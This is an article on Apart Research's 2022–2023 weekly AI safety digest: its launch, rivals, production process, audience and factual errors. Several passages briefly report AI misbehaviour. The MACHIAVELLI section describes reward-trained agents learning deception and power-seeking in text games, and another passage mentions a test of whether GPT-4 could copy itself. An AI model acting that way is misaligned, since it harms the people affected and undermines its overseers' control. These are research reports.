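# The ML and AI Safety Updates, Apart Research's weekly digest of safety research (2022–2023)

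## Why Apart Research started a weekly digest

The ML and AI Safety Updates were a short weekly digest of new research on making artificial intelligence safe. Apart Research, a non-profit, began producing them in September 2022 as YouTube videos of four to six minutes, and added a podcast and an email newsletter that October. Esben Kran, Apart's founder and director, presented the first issue and wrote the announcement explaining the series' purpose. The digest had several names, beginning with the Safe AI Progress Report, and appears to have stopped around the end of April 2023.

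In machine learning (ML), a program learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. ML safety is research on making such programs reliable and harmless. It includes robustness (whether a system still works when its input is strange or hostile), monitoring (whether anyone can notice when it misbehaves) and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend). Interpretability, which Apart introduced to viewers as "the neuroscience of AI", is the study of what happens inside a neural network and why it gives the outputs it does.

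In 2022, much alignment research appeared as posts on three connected forums. LessWrong is the main online home of the rationalist community, whose members are interested in reasoning well, and the Alignment Forum is its more selective sister site. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. Readers of all three vote on posts, and the votes add up to a score called karma. Someone who read only these sites would miss much of the academic work on safety, which was one of Kran's initial complaints.

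### Apart Research and the Alignment Jam

Apart's other projects that autumn also aimed to get more people into safety research without asking much of them at first. In *AI Safety Ideas* (2022), Kran argued that newcomers could enter the field either by taking a part-time course that ended in a small project or by moving to London or Berkeley for about three months of full-time study and research. Many people couldn't do the second because of visas, jobs, families or rejected applications. Kran wanted something open to anyone with a little spare time, and his first attempt was a website, also called AI Safety Ideas, where people could post research questions and take on questions posted by others.

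The Alignment Jam was a more sociable attempt at the same thing. It was a series of weekend hackathons, where small teams build or test something in a limited time, and Apart started the first on 30 September 2022. In *Black Box Investigation Research Hackathon* (2022), Kran and Hallgren invited people to probe language models the way a psychologist probes a human subject, through questions and answers. They also treated the format as an experiment, to learn whether a weekend hackathon could produce real results, give participants research experience, and become a regular way of joining the field.

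Twenty-nine people signed up for the hackathon and fifteen took part, according to Kran's *Results from the language model hackathon* (2022). They worked for 44 hours, mostly in an online meeting space, and submitted seven projects, competing for $2,000 in prizes. One team told GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, always to correct false statements, then gave it claims such as "Eggs are vegan". The model was less truthful when the instructions also asked it to be agreeable. Kran reported that participants' own estimates of how likely they were to work in alignment rose by 12.5% on average. This is weak evidence, because it comes from at most fifteen people who had all chosen to give up a weekend, but it was encouraging enough to continue.

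Apart held the next jam, on interpretability, from 11 to 13 November, which Alignment Jam (2022) billed as 48 hours of intense research. By spring 2023 the series included a non-technical event on AI governance with twelve in-person sites, which *Join the AI governance and interpretability hackathons* advertised to people of all skill levels. Some of the weekend projects were read well beyond the events. LessWrong's *Alignment Jam* page lists one by Joseph Miller and Clement Neo, on a single neuron in the model GPT-2, with 141 karma points. Apart later renamed the series the Apart Sprints.

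The digest was a service for people already in the field and also a way to recruit people for events, including Apart's own hackathons. Kran used the 30 September video to invite viewers to the hackathon that began that day, and the next two videos included notices for the November one. When he announced the newsletter, he said its job included promoting "opportunities in the AI safety space" as well as summarising research.

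### The first videos

The oldest script in the manuscript, the long Google document in which Apart drafted its issues, is dated 8 September 2022. In it Kran introduces himself by first name, welcomes viewers to the Safe AI Progress Report, and discusses OpenAI's account of its safety plans and the objections of the alignment researcher John Wentworth. The source list for 22 September has a YouTube link to the "First SAIPR", and that week's presenter recalled that the first report had discussed training models on human feedback, a main topic of the 8 September script. It is therefore fairly certain that the first video came out on 8 September, give or take a day for editing and upload.

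Six more scripts followed, for 15, 22 and 30 September and 7, 14 and 20 October. A colleague named Thomas presented some of them. On 22 October Kran posted the announcement, titled "Newsletter for Alignment Research: The ML Safety Updates", with the full 20 October issue below it. In the announcement, Apart Research said it had been releasing videos for the past seven weeks. The first and last scripts are six weeks apart, so Kran was presumably counting the seven scripts.

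### The case for another newsletter

Kran first argued that keeping up with any research field is hard, and that the amount of alignment research had grown significantly in the past couple of years, though he gave no figures. The field was still tiny by most standards. A week earlier, the digest had cited an estimate that about 300 people worked full-time on AI safety, and compared it with 98,000 LinkedIn job advertisements that asked for machine learning.

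He then pointed out that much relevant work, such as that on cybersecurity, AI legislation, robustness and monitoring, never reached the effective altruist and rationalist channels. Finally, he argued that the existing newsletters went deep into theory and none gave a weekly account of what had just happened. A digest of the past week's work, inside and outside the forums, would fill the gap.

To his credit Kran listed the competition. He named five publications, with a rough frequency for most of them.

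| Publication | Who ran it | How often, by Kran's account | What it offered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ML Safety Newsletter | Dan Hendrycks | Every month | Summaries of new ML safety research |
| AGISF newsletter | BlueDot Impact, which ran the AGI Safety Fundamentals courses | Somewhat regularly, about monthly | Opportunities, for over 1,000 subscribers |
| Quintin's paper reviews | Quintin Pope | About weekly | Comprehensive reviews of work in or near AI safety |
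| YouTube channel | Rob Miles | Four short videos in the past year | Explanations of key concepts |
| Machine Alignment Monday | Scott Alexander | Sometimes, about monthly | Discussion of new AI safety research |

Four of the five were plainly not weekly. The ML Safety Newsletter came closest in breadth, since Hendrycks worked from the machine-learning side and covered papers that forum readers tended to miss. Kran's only argument for his digest over Hendrycks's newsletter was that it came out more often, and he never quite explained why that mattered. A paper is as readable after three weeks as after three days, but a notice with a deadline can expire. The issue attached to the announcement included a notice that applications for SERI MATS, a paid two-month research fellowship, would close that Sunday, the day after Kran posted it. A monthly newsletter could easily have missed that deadline.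 Weekly publication probably helped the notices more than the research summaries.

Kran also went through eight places where research news appeared unsorted: the three forums, Twitter, Discord servers, Slack groups, Medium blogs, and a section of Reddit where the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, shared papers. He said the Reddit feed already carried work on robustness and monitoring that the usual safety channels lacked. A reader could therefore find the outside literature by checking eight feeds every week. Few people would do that, which seems a better reason for a digest than any shortcoming of the five publications.

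### Two weekly rivals

Pope's reviews cast doubt on the claim that nobody offered a weekly overview. He posted his first roundup on 10 September 2022, two days after the first Apart script, and others on 19 September, 28 September and 10 October. The gaps were nine, nine and twelve days, so "about weekly" slightly overstated their frequency.

The larger difference was Pope's aim, which was to make alignment researchers aware of existing papers that might help their own work, whether or not the papers were new. He copied out the abstracts, ten of them in the first week, and added his opinions. He soon settled on one technical theme at a time. *QAPR 3* dealt with papers that use interpretability to guide a network's training. The fourth roundup was about the inductive biases of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method, which favours some solutions over others that fit the data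 equally well. It came out a week later than planned because Pope kept finding relevant papers, and it covered sixteen instead of his usual nine or so. The roundups were excellent material for specialists, but they did not report the week's news and left out legislation, fellowships and jobs.

The two series fitted together rather well. Apart recommended Quintin Pope's on 15 September, and on 14 October it summarised the sixteen papers he had covered in one paragraph. Pope's series weakens Kran's wording more than Kran's argument. It also proved an unreliable alternative, though Kran could not have known this in October. After the fourth roundup, Pope published no more until July 2023, when he credited Cavendish Labs and a Lightspeed grant with letting him restart.

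Kran's list omits a more awkward comparison, the Alignment Newsletter, which Rohin Shah started in 2018, four years before Apart's digest. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley and later became a researcher at DeepMind. The newsletter offered weekly summaries of new alignment research, with opinions on them. It had more than 2,600 subscribers in May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page. Robert Miles, whom Kran listed only for his videos, read it aloud as a podcast.

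By the autumn of 2022, however, the Alignment Newsletter had stopped coming out. Shah opened issue 172 by apologising for a long hiatus. He wrote that he had been busy and "a bit tired of writing it", and that he did not think he could realistically commit to publishing weekly. The podcast version, *Alignment Newsletter #172* (2022), came out on 5 July. The most recent episode listed in *Alignment Newsletter Podcast* (Shah, 2022) is dated 21 July, seven weeks before Apart's first script. Kran did not name Shah, but may have had him in mind when he wrote that some existing resources had not kept up to date over the past year.

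Kran's claim holds for October 2022 even with Shah taken into account, but the emphasis should be on how hard it was to find somebody who would keep writing a weekly digest. People in the field had known for years how to make one and had shown that they would subscribe to it.

### Four risks and four promises

After making his argument, Kran listed ways the digest could do harm and made a promise about each. He had done much the same when he announced AI Safety Ideas.

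His first concern was that Apart might misrepresent someone's research or views, which was a real danger on a weekly schedule. He promised to link to the manuscript in the description of every issue so that anyone, including the researchers concerned, could comment on the text and Apart could add corrections. This depended on busy people reading a summary of their own work and caring enough to object.

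The second worry was that the digest might reinforce an existing paradigm and so limit new ideas. If a newsletter reports mostly what is already popular, readers will take the popular questions for the important ones. Kran promised to look beyond the traditional safety channels every week and not to pass over an article because it had too little karma. The issue he attached to the announcement still relied mostly on those channels. Nine of the twelve sources Apart listed for it were posts on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and none of its items was mainly about cybersecurity, legislation, robustness or monitoring, the four areas he had just called neglected. The earlier issue of 14 October was better in this respect, as its first four items were all based on research papers.

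Kran's third concern was that a clumsy picture of AI safety could lead machine-learning researchers and public figures to stigmatise the field. This was plausible. On 7 October the digest had run a segment called "Scary progress in AI", and in the same issue Thomas had told viewers it was "a concerning point" that Yann LeCun, the head of AI at Meta, had proposed a path towards artificial general intelligence. An ordinary machine-learning researcher might well have heard hostility in that. Kran's remedy, the vaguest of the four, was to try to improve how the community gave feedback, so that the digest would "integrate rather than separate from" the machine-learning field. It is hard to see how this would have worked, because the people most likely to send comments were already sympathetic.

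Last, Apart might stop publishing the digest, and its past existence might keep anyone else from starting a new one. Shah's newsletter shows how this can happen. He had said in July that he meant to continue, so a potential successor could reasonably have waited for him. Kran promised to announce publicly if Apart stopped making the episodes and to call for others to take over. If no one could, he would be "very public about the complete shutdown of the series" so that others could fill the gap. This was the easiest of the promises to keep, since it required a single post, and the easiest for an outsider to check.

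## How an issue was made and published

Apart added new issues at the top of its manuscript and kept the old drafts underneath, including a few unfinished ones. Readers can therefore trace the work from a list of links to a script, and then to YouTube, a podcast, a newsletter, LessWrong and social media.

### Collecting the week's research

The least finished draft, for W11 in March 2023, contains five links. Three lead to papers, each listed with its authors' names, a few subject tags and a note on the finding. The other two lead to Alignment Forum posts and have only titles.

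One of the papers, by Nora Belrose and colleagues, described a way to read a language model's prediction before the model has finished computing it. A language model processes text through a series of layers, and an older method, the logit lens, converts the contents of a middle layer directly into words. Belrose and colleagues thought this was unreliable, so they trained a separate "translator" for each layer to produce output close to the model's final prediction. They called the result the tuned lens. The note-taker at Apart explained the paper in about ninety words and added the comment "Interesting method!"

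Ninety words is more than most papers got in a finished issue. If other weeks began like this one, the person collecting papers read more of each than the issue covered. Judging by the manuscript, the audience heard about none of the five items from W11. It has no script for that week, and none of the items appears in the four later drafts.

News could also change the plan for an issue. The W10 writer came in on a Monday planning a special feature on the Japan Alignment Conference, a two-day meeting in Tokyo, and watched all six hours of recordings. Then OpenAI released GPT-4. The script, written the next day, opens with GPT-4 and its technical report, followed by Anthropic's safety strategy and then the conference. Most of the autumn scripts are dated Friday, and Apart had announced a move to Mondays in W07, but this script was ready on Wednesday at the earliest.

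### The template

The manuscript has two sections headed "Week 50", and one of them is a blank template. It begins with lines for the title, the thumbnail text and a table of contents. The script follows, with a greeting and the date, four headlines above filler such as "Blah blah blah", three slots for minor news, a list of opportunities and a farewell. The template ends with space for the sources, a video description with timestamps, a social-media post and the text of the LessWrong linkpost (a forum post that links to the newsletter and repeats its text).

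The form still contains some old text. The greeting gives the date as 25 November, three weeks too early, the timestamps come from W45, and the social-media post is about W46's news, the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind one of the field's largest funders. Apart evidently made the template by copying an old issue and deleting most of it. The draft for W05 also repeats W04's social-media post word for word, including the link to W04's video, though someone may have corrected it before posting.

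The published issues followed the form closely. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety MLAISU W49* (2022) has the series of headlines, the opportunities and the standard farewell, "This has been the ML & AI safety update." It omits only the dated greeting that was in the draft. In 2023 the presenters dropped the date but usually kept the order: a preview, a few longer items, a quick round of other research, opportunities and a goodbye.

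### W04 from script to publication

The draft for W04, from late January 2023, is complete. Its script opens with a preview of the contents and a request to stay until the end for the opportunities. The first item is about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns to produce answers that people rate highly. Paul Christiano, who had introduced the idea in a 2015 blog post, had just published an assessment of whether this work had done more to align AI or to speed up its development. Apart reported his conclusion that the work had been net positive, along with two of his replies to critics.

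The next item is the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks at which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task tests whether models can tell if a conclusion follows from its premises. For example, if John has a dog whenever he has a pet, and he has no dog, then he has no pet. Larger models were worse at recognising that this conclusion follows. The script describes three of the round's seven winners and refers people to the organisers' report for the other four. The last item is Apart's own interpretability hackathon, which had produced fifteen projects, and the script describes all four winners.

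Someone then read the script aloud for the video and podcast, and the written version became the newsletter and linkpost. The description for the video and podcast repeats the preview and lists the opportunities and ten sources. For social media, Apart prepared a sentence about the contents, a link to the video, the list of opportunities and four hashtags that link to LinkedIn.

Only the titles changed much. The main title was "Was ChatGPT a good idea?", while the LessWrong title was "Meme machine? [MLAISU W04]", where MLAISU stands for ML and AI Safety Update. The thumbnail text was "DeepMind Warnings", although the script never mentions DeepMind. The same text had appeared on the thumbnail for W03, which reported a warning about AI from DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

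In other weeks Apart wrote one title for YouTube and a calmer one for the forum. W07 was "Bing Wants to Kill Humanity" on YouTube and "Bing misalignment" on the forum. The W10 video was titled "A Self-Replicating GPT-4!", but in the script Apart reported only that the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, had tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself. A machine-learning researcher who saw only the title would have been misled, which is hard to reconcile with Kran's worry about stigmatising the field.

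Using one script for everything took little effort, but the wording sometimes didn't suit the format. For example, the linkpost for W49 refers readers to more information on one item "in the description", which a forum post does not have.

### Jobs, courses and prizes

W04 ended with four opportunities: a fellowship for people from biology and the social sciences, the Effective Altruism Global conference in London, an introductory course from the Center for AI Safety, and a competition with a $50,000 prize pool. They appear in the script, the description and the social-media post, which lists them after covering the research in a single sentence.

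Apart chose a handful of these notices to share each week but found few of them itself. The template lists "misc Slack-channels" and the opportunities page of AGISF, BlueDot Impact's course programme, as places to check. From January Apart also used aisafety.training, a new website with a calendar of events. It thanked BlueDot Impact or AGISF on air for their help in several issues, and in W04 it thanked AI Safety Support as well.

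The notices varied widely. W48 included a call for research leads at AI Safety Camp, a virtual programme lasting three and a half months, and another for people to test a table-top game about AI risk. W49 reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had doubled its speculative grants to make up for lost FTX money. Most issues also advertised an Apart hackathon. Some notices appeared just before their deadlines. The deadline for a set of workshops in Oxford was the day W50 came out, and the deadline for a course on information security was the day after W13.

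### How much fits in a few minutes

By December the videos were longer than their original four to six minutes. In W48 and W49 the opportunities section began more than seven and a half minutes in. Apart's timestamps show how long a video covered a single piece of research.

| Issue | Segment | Time in the video | Items | Average per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W44 | Other news | 4:30 to 5:30 | 4 | 15 seconds |
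| W45 | Redwood Research's study of GPT-2 | 2:30 to 3:25 | 1 | 55 seconds |
| W48 | The NeurIPS conference | 1:10 to 4:42 | A keynote and 8 others | 24 seconds |
| W49 | The NeurIPS safety workshop | 4:13 to 7:45 | 15 | 14 seconds |

Kran attended NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, that year. The W48 segment covered a keynote and eight other items in 212 seconds, so those eight averaged less than 27 seconds each. The workshop segment a week later was the same length but covered fifteen papers. W01, after the Christmas break, ran nearly ten minutes but covered three weeks of research, or little more than three minutes per week.

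At W48's speaking pace, fourteen seconds is a little over thirty words. The effect is clearest in a study that Apart covered three times. Redwood Research, a non-profit safety lab, had worked out how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Drake and Yoojin went to the store, Yoojin gave a drink to…", where the correct answer is Drake.

In W44 Apart used this example to describe how the model's attention heads, which move information between words, divide the work. Some detect the repeated name, some suppress particular words, and later ones raise or lower the chance of "Drake" as the answer. In W45 Apart spent 55 seconds on the study, adding that there were 26 heads in seven groups and that they passed each other pointers to a piece of information instead of copying it. In W49 the study was one of the fifteen workshop papers, and Apart said only that the researchers had found a circuit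 for "indirect object identification" with "name mover" heads.

Readers who remembered the earlier issues would have recognised the study immediately, but newcomers would have learned almost nothing, even though Apart described the digest in W10 as "a newsletter for entrants in AI safety".

A little more time allowed Apart to include results. Earlier in W49, it spent 33 seconds on a DeepMind language model that takes in people's conflicting opinions and writes a statement they might all accept. Apart reported that participants accepted 70% of the model's statements and compared these with statements written by people, but did not say how many people took part or what they disagreed about. In half a minute, a listener can learn what researchers tried and which way the result went, and can decide whether to read the paper, but cannot judge whether to believe the result.

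The written versions helped by linking to the sources, but for the W49 workshop papers, twelve of the fifteen links in Apart's source list lead to posters, which are themselves summaries. Apart compiled the list before the workshop began, so it could not draw on the talks or on criticism from the audience.

### Corrections

Readers could object by commenting under the post or the video, commenting in the manuscript, filling in an anonymous form, writing to Apart or booking a meeting. In the linkpost text drafted for W45, W46 and W47, Apart again invited corrections through the comments or the manuscript and said it would update the text where possible.

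The offer is missing from the linkpost text for W49, all the 2023 drafts, and the published versions of W48 and W49. None of the video descriptions drafted after Kran's promise includes a link to the manuscript. Apart may have added the link when uploading, or decided that regular readers knew where to comment. A researcher who came across a summary of their own paper in January would still have had to work out how to get it changed.

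Apart could correct the newsletter and the linkpost quickly, but it would have had to record the video and podcast again to correct them. It also kept no list of changes in the manuscript, so people who had read or heard an earlier version had no easy way to learn of the error.

### Who wrote and presented the issues

Thomas presented some of the first videos and was still presenting on 28 October 2022. He also did some of the preparation. The W45 draft contains a note for him to go through the AGISF page and choose opportunities that were not in the previous issue. Apart does not give his surname, and it is unclear whether he wrote the research summaries he read out.

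In *NeurIPS Safety and ChatGPT MLAISU W48* (2022), Esben Kran introduced himself by first name and talked about walking among the posters at NeurIPS. He probably wrote W50 too, since its author mentions chatting with researchers at the conference about computer chips. No later script names its presenter, and the notes for W11 are unsigned.

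## What the digest reported, and how accurately

Apart's manuscript contains twenty-two scripts, running from the launch issue of 20 October 2022 to Newsletter #28 in late April 2023. The table lists the lead subject and one other item for eleven of them. Existential risk means the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

| Issue | Lead subject | Also covered |
| --- | --- | --- |
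| 20 October 2022 | Counterarguments to the case for existential risk | Why human-level AI may arrive within 20 years |
| W45, 2022 | The collapse of FTX | How people work with AI advisers |
| W48, 2022 | The release of ChatGPT | An amendment to the EU's AI Act |
| W01, 2023 | 200 open problems in interpretability | AI systems that help to improve other AI systems |
| W02, 2023 | Robustness to strange or hostile inputs | Whether AI systems will have incentives to work against humans |
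| W06, 2023 | Microsoft and Google's race in AI search | Lessons from the nuclear arms race |
| W08–09, 2023 | How a Go-playing network reads the board | OpenAI's plans for very capable AI |
| W10, 2023 | The release of GPT-4 | Anthropic's safety strategy |
| W13, 2023 | An open letter asking for a six-month pause | Apart's hackathon on AI governance |
| W14, 2023 | A test of ethics in text games | A plan for monitoring AI chips |
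| #27, 2023 | Pythia, a set of open language models | Criticism of high estimates of AI risk |

### Company news, funding and policy

ChatGPT changed the mix of subjects for a while. None of the six scripts before its release opened with a commercial product, though the 7 October script opened with company news about a $20 million start-up and Meta's video generator, and W47 came close with Cicero, a Meta program that plays the board game Diplomacy. Five of the sixteen scripts from W48 onwards opened with commercial products: two on ChatGPT in December, two on Microsoft's and Google's chatbots in February, and one on GPT-4 in March. The January issues opened with interpretability, robustness and human feedback. By W14 Apart was telling readers there were "way too many" AI updates to list in a week, and it sent them to other channels. The last three issues opened with research.

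The FTX collapse was the story that mattered most directly to many readers, because it affected their salaries. As late as 28 October, Apart was advertising a prize of up to $1.5 million that the FTX Future Fund was offering to anyone who could change its mind about AI risk. Two weeks later, W45 opened with FTX's failure, three days after its chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, admitted that the exchange was short of cash. Apart said that FTX had mishandled its customers' money. This was a strong claim to make so early, but a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later. In W46, Apart reported that the Future Fund's whole team had resigned and that Open Philanthropy, the field's other large funder, was taking a month to reassess. It also told readers about emergency grants of under $10,000 and passed on Open Philanthropy's advice to put new commitments on hold.

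Policy coverage was thinner and less careful. In W48 Apart called it "great news" that the EU's draft AI Act had gained an amendment on general-purpose systems, and quoted a clause from it. The linked file is dated 13 May in its name, so the text was probably more than six months old. Apart was right about the direction of EU policy, however. The EU later passed the Act, and its rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

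Kran had promised to look beyond the usual safety forums, and Apart did this better in some weeks than in others. Eight of the thirteen sources listed for W50 are Alignment Forum posts, while none of the twelve listed for W02 comes from a forum. Apart also regularly covered sceptics, including two Harvard professors who doubted that AI systems would take over by out-planning people, Nuño Sempere, who criticised an 80% estimate of extinction by 2070, and David Thorstad, who complained that parts of the standard risk calculations have little data or argument behind them. It was less forthright in #27, where it mentioned an anonymous critique of "one of the largest AI safety non-profit labs" without naming the lab. The link's address shows that the lab was Redwood Research, whose new paper Apart had recommended earlier in the same issue.

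### Two summaries that hold up

The launch issue led with an essay by Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies the long-term prospects of AI. Grace set out the usual case for existential risk in three steps: AI systems that surpass humans will be goal-directed, meaning they will work to bring about particular outcomes; their goals will be bad for people; and they will be able to overpower humanity. The case needs all three steps, and Grace found gaps in each.

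Against the first step, she argued that useful software can have limited aims without trying to maximise anything, and that commercial pressure may not make it goal-directed enough to be dangerous. Against the second, she argued that image generators learn from examples to draw faces without leaving out the noses, so an AI might learn human values equally well. She added that an AI with only short-term goals might be useful and have little reason to seize power. Against the third, she argued that an AI would have to beat people with other AI tools, and would need people's trust before it could run anything important.

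Apart followed this structure closely and accurately reported her conclusion that catastrophe did not look overwhelmingly likely, but that there was enough uncertainty to justify concern. It also covered a reply by Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, who expected the gap between AI and human abilities to be large. They thought slightly misaligned AI would be safe only if it helped people avoid building something more capable and worse.

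The summary has three faults. Grace used the example of a Stone Age genius, who could not have reached space, to show that human power comes more from accumulated knowledge and cooperation than from individual intelligence. Apart took the example to mean that intelligence is a "nuanced concept", which loses most of the point. It also left out her final objection, that the same three steps would seem to prove that corporations must destroy the world. The published version also says that AI safety is a relevant concern "despite the relatively low chance of catastrophe", a phrase not in the manuscript. Grace had said only that she did not see why anyone would think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely, which is compatible with a one-in-two chance. For half a page on a long essay, this is still a good summary. Researchers still dispute all three steps in 2026, although AI systems are now much more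 capable.

The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which opened W14, is an experiment and so easier to check. Alexander Pan and colleagues collected 134 choose-your-own-adventure text games and used a language model to label more than half a million scenes for harms such as deception and seeking power. They could then record both the points a program won and the harm it did. A program trained by trial and error to win as many points as possible behaved worse than one that chose its actions at random. Pan and colleagues also found that fairly simple methods, such as instructing a language model to act morally, reduced the harm.

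Apart correctly reported the size of the benchmark, the comparison with random play and the existence of remedies. It called the scenarios realistic, but also mentioned that the programs were playing text-based games. The setting matters because adventure stories often reward scheming to make a better plot, so a program trained to maximise points will learn to scheme. The experiment shows that training for reward can produce bad behaviour where the reward favours it. It doesn't show how often rewards outside fiction favour bad behaviour, a question that is more pressing in 2026, when companies run AI agents on real websites and code.

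### Mistakes in names and numbers

Apart made its clearest errors in the details around the research. In #27, for example, it described Pythia as eight models with between 19 million and 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The mistake is understandable, but Stella Biderman and colleagues released sixteen models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained each of eight sizes twice, once on a large public collection of text and once on a copy with duplicates removed. They also published 154 snapshots of every model, so that other researchers could see when an ability appears during training and whether it appears earlier in larger models.

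The 19 million figure leaves out two tables, one that Pythia uses to turn pieces of text into numbers and another that turns numbers back into text. In the smallest model, each table has about 50,000 rows of 512 numbers, or roughly 51.5 million parameters for the pair. The rest of the model has 18.9 million, which brings the total to 70 million. Apart therefore left the tables out at the bottom of the range and included them at the top. This inconsistency would have misled few readers about anything important. The models are tiny by 2026 standards, but interpretability researchers still use them because few others come with such a full record of their training.

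W01 makes a plainer mistake, crediting the blog series "More is Different" to Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher whose report on power-seeking AI Apart had discussed in October. The link leads to the blog of the real author, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. The series was the favourite when Vael Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine-learning researchers which of eight introductions to AI safety they found most convincing. It argues that AI systems will start to behave in new ways as they grow, so researchers cannot rely only on experiments with today's systems and should also take thought experiments seriously. Apart summarised this argument well.

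The wrong name appears twice in the script and again in the source list. The error matters more than most such slips because the study examined what persuades machine-learning researchers, and the winning author was one of them. The linkpost for W01 received no comments, according to LessWrong's *Apart Research* page, and the manuscript still names Carlsmith. The series has held up well, since by 2026 larger models had gained many abilities that smaller ones lacked.

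In W50 the error spoiled the conclusion. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, a group that forecasts AI progress, had estimated how fast graphics chips could become before their transistors reached the smallest possible size. Apart gave the limit as 1e15 FLOP/s, or a quadrillion arithmetic operations per second. It compared this with about 1e29 FLOP/s for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a figure it attributed to the forecaster Ajeya Cotra. AGI is roughly an AI that is better than people at most tasks. The comparison made AGI look much further away than Cotra had thought, and Apart said this "brings hope" that people could avoid building it.

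The chip limit is a speed, but Cotra was estimating the total number of operations needed to train a system, however long that takes. Apart's own description should have made this clear, since it bases the estimate on the computation a person does in a lifetime. Cotra started with a brain that performs about 1e15 operations per second, which comes to 1e24 operations over a billion seconds, or about 32 years. She then allowed for machines learning less efficiently than people.

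If 1e29 were a speed, matching it would take 100 trillion chips. As a total, it is within reach of a very large project:

- A million chips at the limit perform 1e6 × 1e15 = 1e21 operations per second.
- A year has about 3.2e7 seconds, so at full use they perform about 3.2e28 operations a year.
- They would reach 1e29 in a little over three years, and ten million chips would do it in about four months.

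Real chips never run at full capacity, so the true times would be longer. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also gave a range for the limit, from 1e14 to 1e15, and at the lower end a million chips would need more than thirty years. But the limit applied to single-precision arithmetic, while AI developers mostly train models with less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 chip could already perform about 1e15 of these less precise operations per second in 2022. By 2025 the largest training runs had passed 1e26 operations, so less than a thousandfold increase remained.

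Apart also misreported the date in the Epoch forecast. In the script, progress stops before 2033, but the note in the script's own source list gives 2027 to 2035, as Hobbhahn and Besiroglu wrote. On LessWrong, the W50 linkpost drew seven comments, while the other five linkposts from W48 to W03 drew two in total. Apart had promised to add corrections to the manuscript, but it still gives Cotra's figure in FLOP/s.

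Sometimes the digest got the facts right but used too strong a verb. In W44, Apart said that Michael Cohen "shows" that the chance of existential catastrophe from AI is above 35%. Cohen had made an argument and assigned his own probabilities to it. No one can show such a number the way Pan and colleagues showed how a program behaved in a game. Newcomers to the field were the least likely to notice the difference.

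### Apart's own hackathons

Apart's hackathons were the only subject on which it had news before anyone else, and the one on which it had most to gain from good news. It organised the events, helped choose the winners, announced the results and then advertised the next event, often in the same issue. It never hid its role, and it called them "our" hackathons in its scripts. It treated its own researchers similarly. Both W48 and W49 included a paper on safer exploration in reinforcement learning by "our very own Fazl Barez".

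| Issue | Event | Figures Apart gave |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W46, November 2022 | Interpretability | 147 participants, 25 submissions |
| W04, January 2023 | Interpretability | 15 projects |
| W13, March 2023 | AI governance | More than 120 participants |

The first hackathon produced seven projects from fifteen people, or about two people per project. The November figures give almost six per submission, so the 147 participants probably include many who signed up but never submitted anything. In W13 Apart also said that participants had come from "all 7 continents", which seems unlikely because that would include Antarctica.

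Apart could be just as generous in describing the results. One hackathon was about scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose work is too difficult or too plentiful for people to check. The winning projects were a way for models to supervise one another, a measure of cooperation based on the board game Codenames, and a study of how well models of different sizes reverse words. Apart opened W07 by saying that "scaling oversight seems like a solvable problem from our latest hackathon results". Three weekend projects could not support that claim, and the problem remains unsolved in 2026. Later in the script Apart called the projects "promising examples", which was fair.

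The governance hackathon got the longest segment in W13, longer than the one on the open letter, and no outside paper on governance got nearly as much space. Apart described ten entries, including a tax on large training runs, a US agency for AI modelled on the Food and Drug Administration, and impact assessments like those that European law requires for construction projects. It said that the tax would cost developers of small models nothing and that most attempts to avoid it would fail, apparently relying on the entrants' own claims. It criticised only one project, an attempt to have GPT-4 assess AI project proposals, which it said had "limited results".

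Even so, readers could hardly have found some of this news elsewhere. In W04, Apart described the winners of the January hackathon within a week of the event. Miller and Neo had found a neuron in GPT-2 that makes the model predict the word "an", and another entrant had written a program that automatically describes what individual neurons respond to. LessWrong lists what looks like the hackathon's full write-up under 13 April, eleven weeks later. The November results, however, were already available in a separate post that Apart had published the day before W46 came out.

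The best projects deserved the attention. The team that won third prize in November examined ROME and MEMIT, two methods for changing a single fact in a language model without retraining it. It found that an edit also changed the model's answers to other sentences that shared words with the fact. Seven weeks later, in W01, Apart reported that Jacques Thibodeau had found a similar weakness in ROME: it mostly altered associations between words, not knowledge of the things they stand for. Members of the hackathon team developed their project into a 2023 paper for the Association for Computational Linguistics, with Kran and Barez among the co-authors.

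## Who followed it, and how it ended

In W10 Apart called its readers "entrants in AI safety", but in its scripts and drafts it never said how many subscribers, viewers or listeners it had. Most of the public evidence about its audience comes from karma scores and comments on LessWrong, which lists seven posts from the digest.

| Post | Date | Points | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Launch announcement | 22 October 2022 | 26 | 0 |
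| W48 | 2 December 2022 | 3 | 0 |
| W49 | 9 December 2022 | 19 | 0 |
| W50 | 16 December 2022 | 12 | 7 |
| W01 | 6 January 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| W02 | 13 January 2023 | 10 | 0 |
| W03 | 20 January 2023 | 5 | 2 |

The six weekly issues have 54 points in total, an average of nine, while Apart's post on the results of its November hackathon has 81. Points also don't equal the number of voters. LessWrong gives more weight to votes from members with high karma, and every post starts with a vote from its author, so W48 may have had almost no other voters. W50 drew most of the comments, perhaps because readers wanted to argue about the question in its title, "Will Machines Ever Rule the World?"

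The scores were low partly because of who was voting. Daily LessWrong readers had already seen many of the posts Apart summarised, and needed a digest less than a student who had just heard of alignment. The list also stops at W03, but Apart drafted LessWrong titles for five later issues, up to W10, and may have posted them without the tag needed to appear on it.

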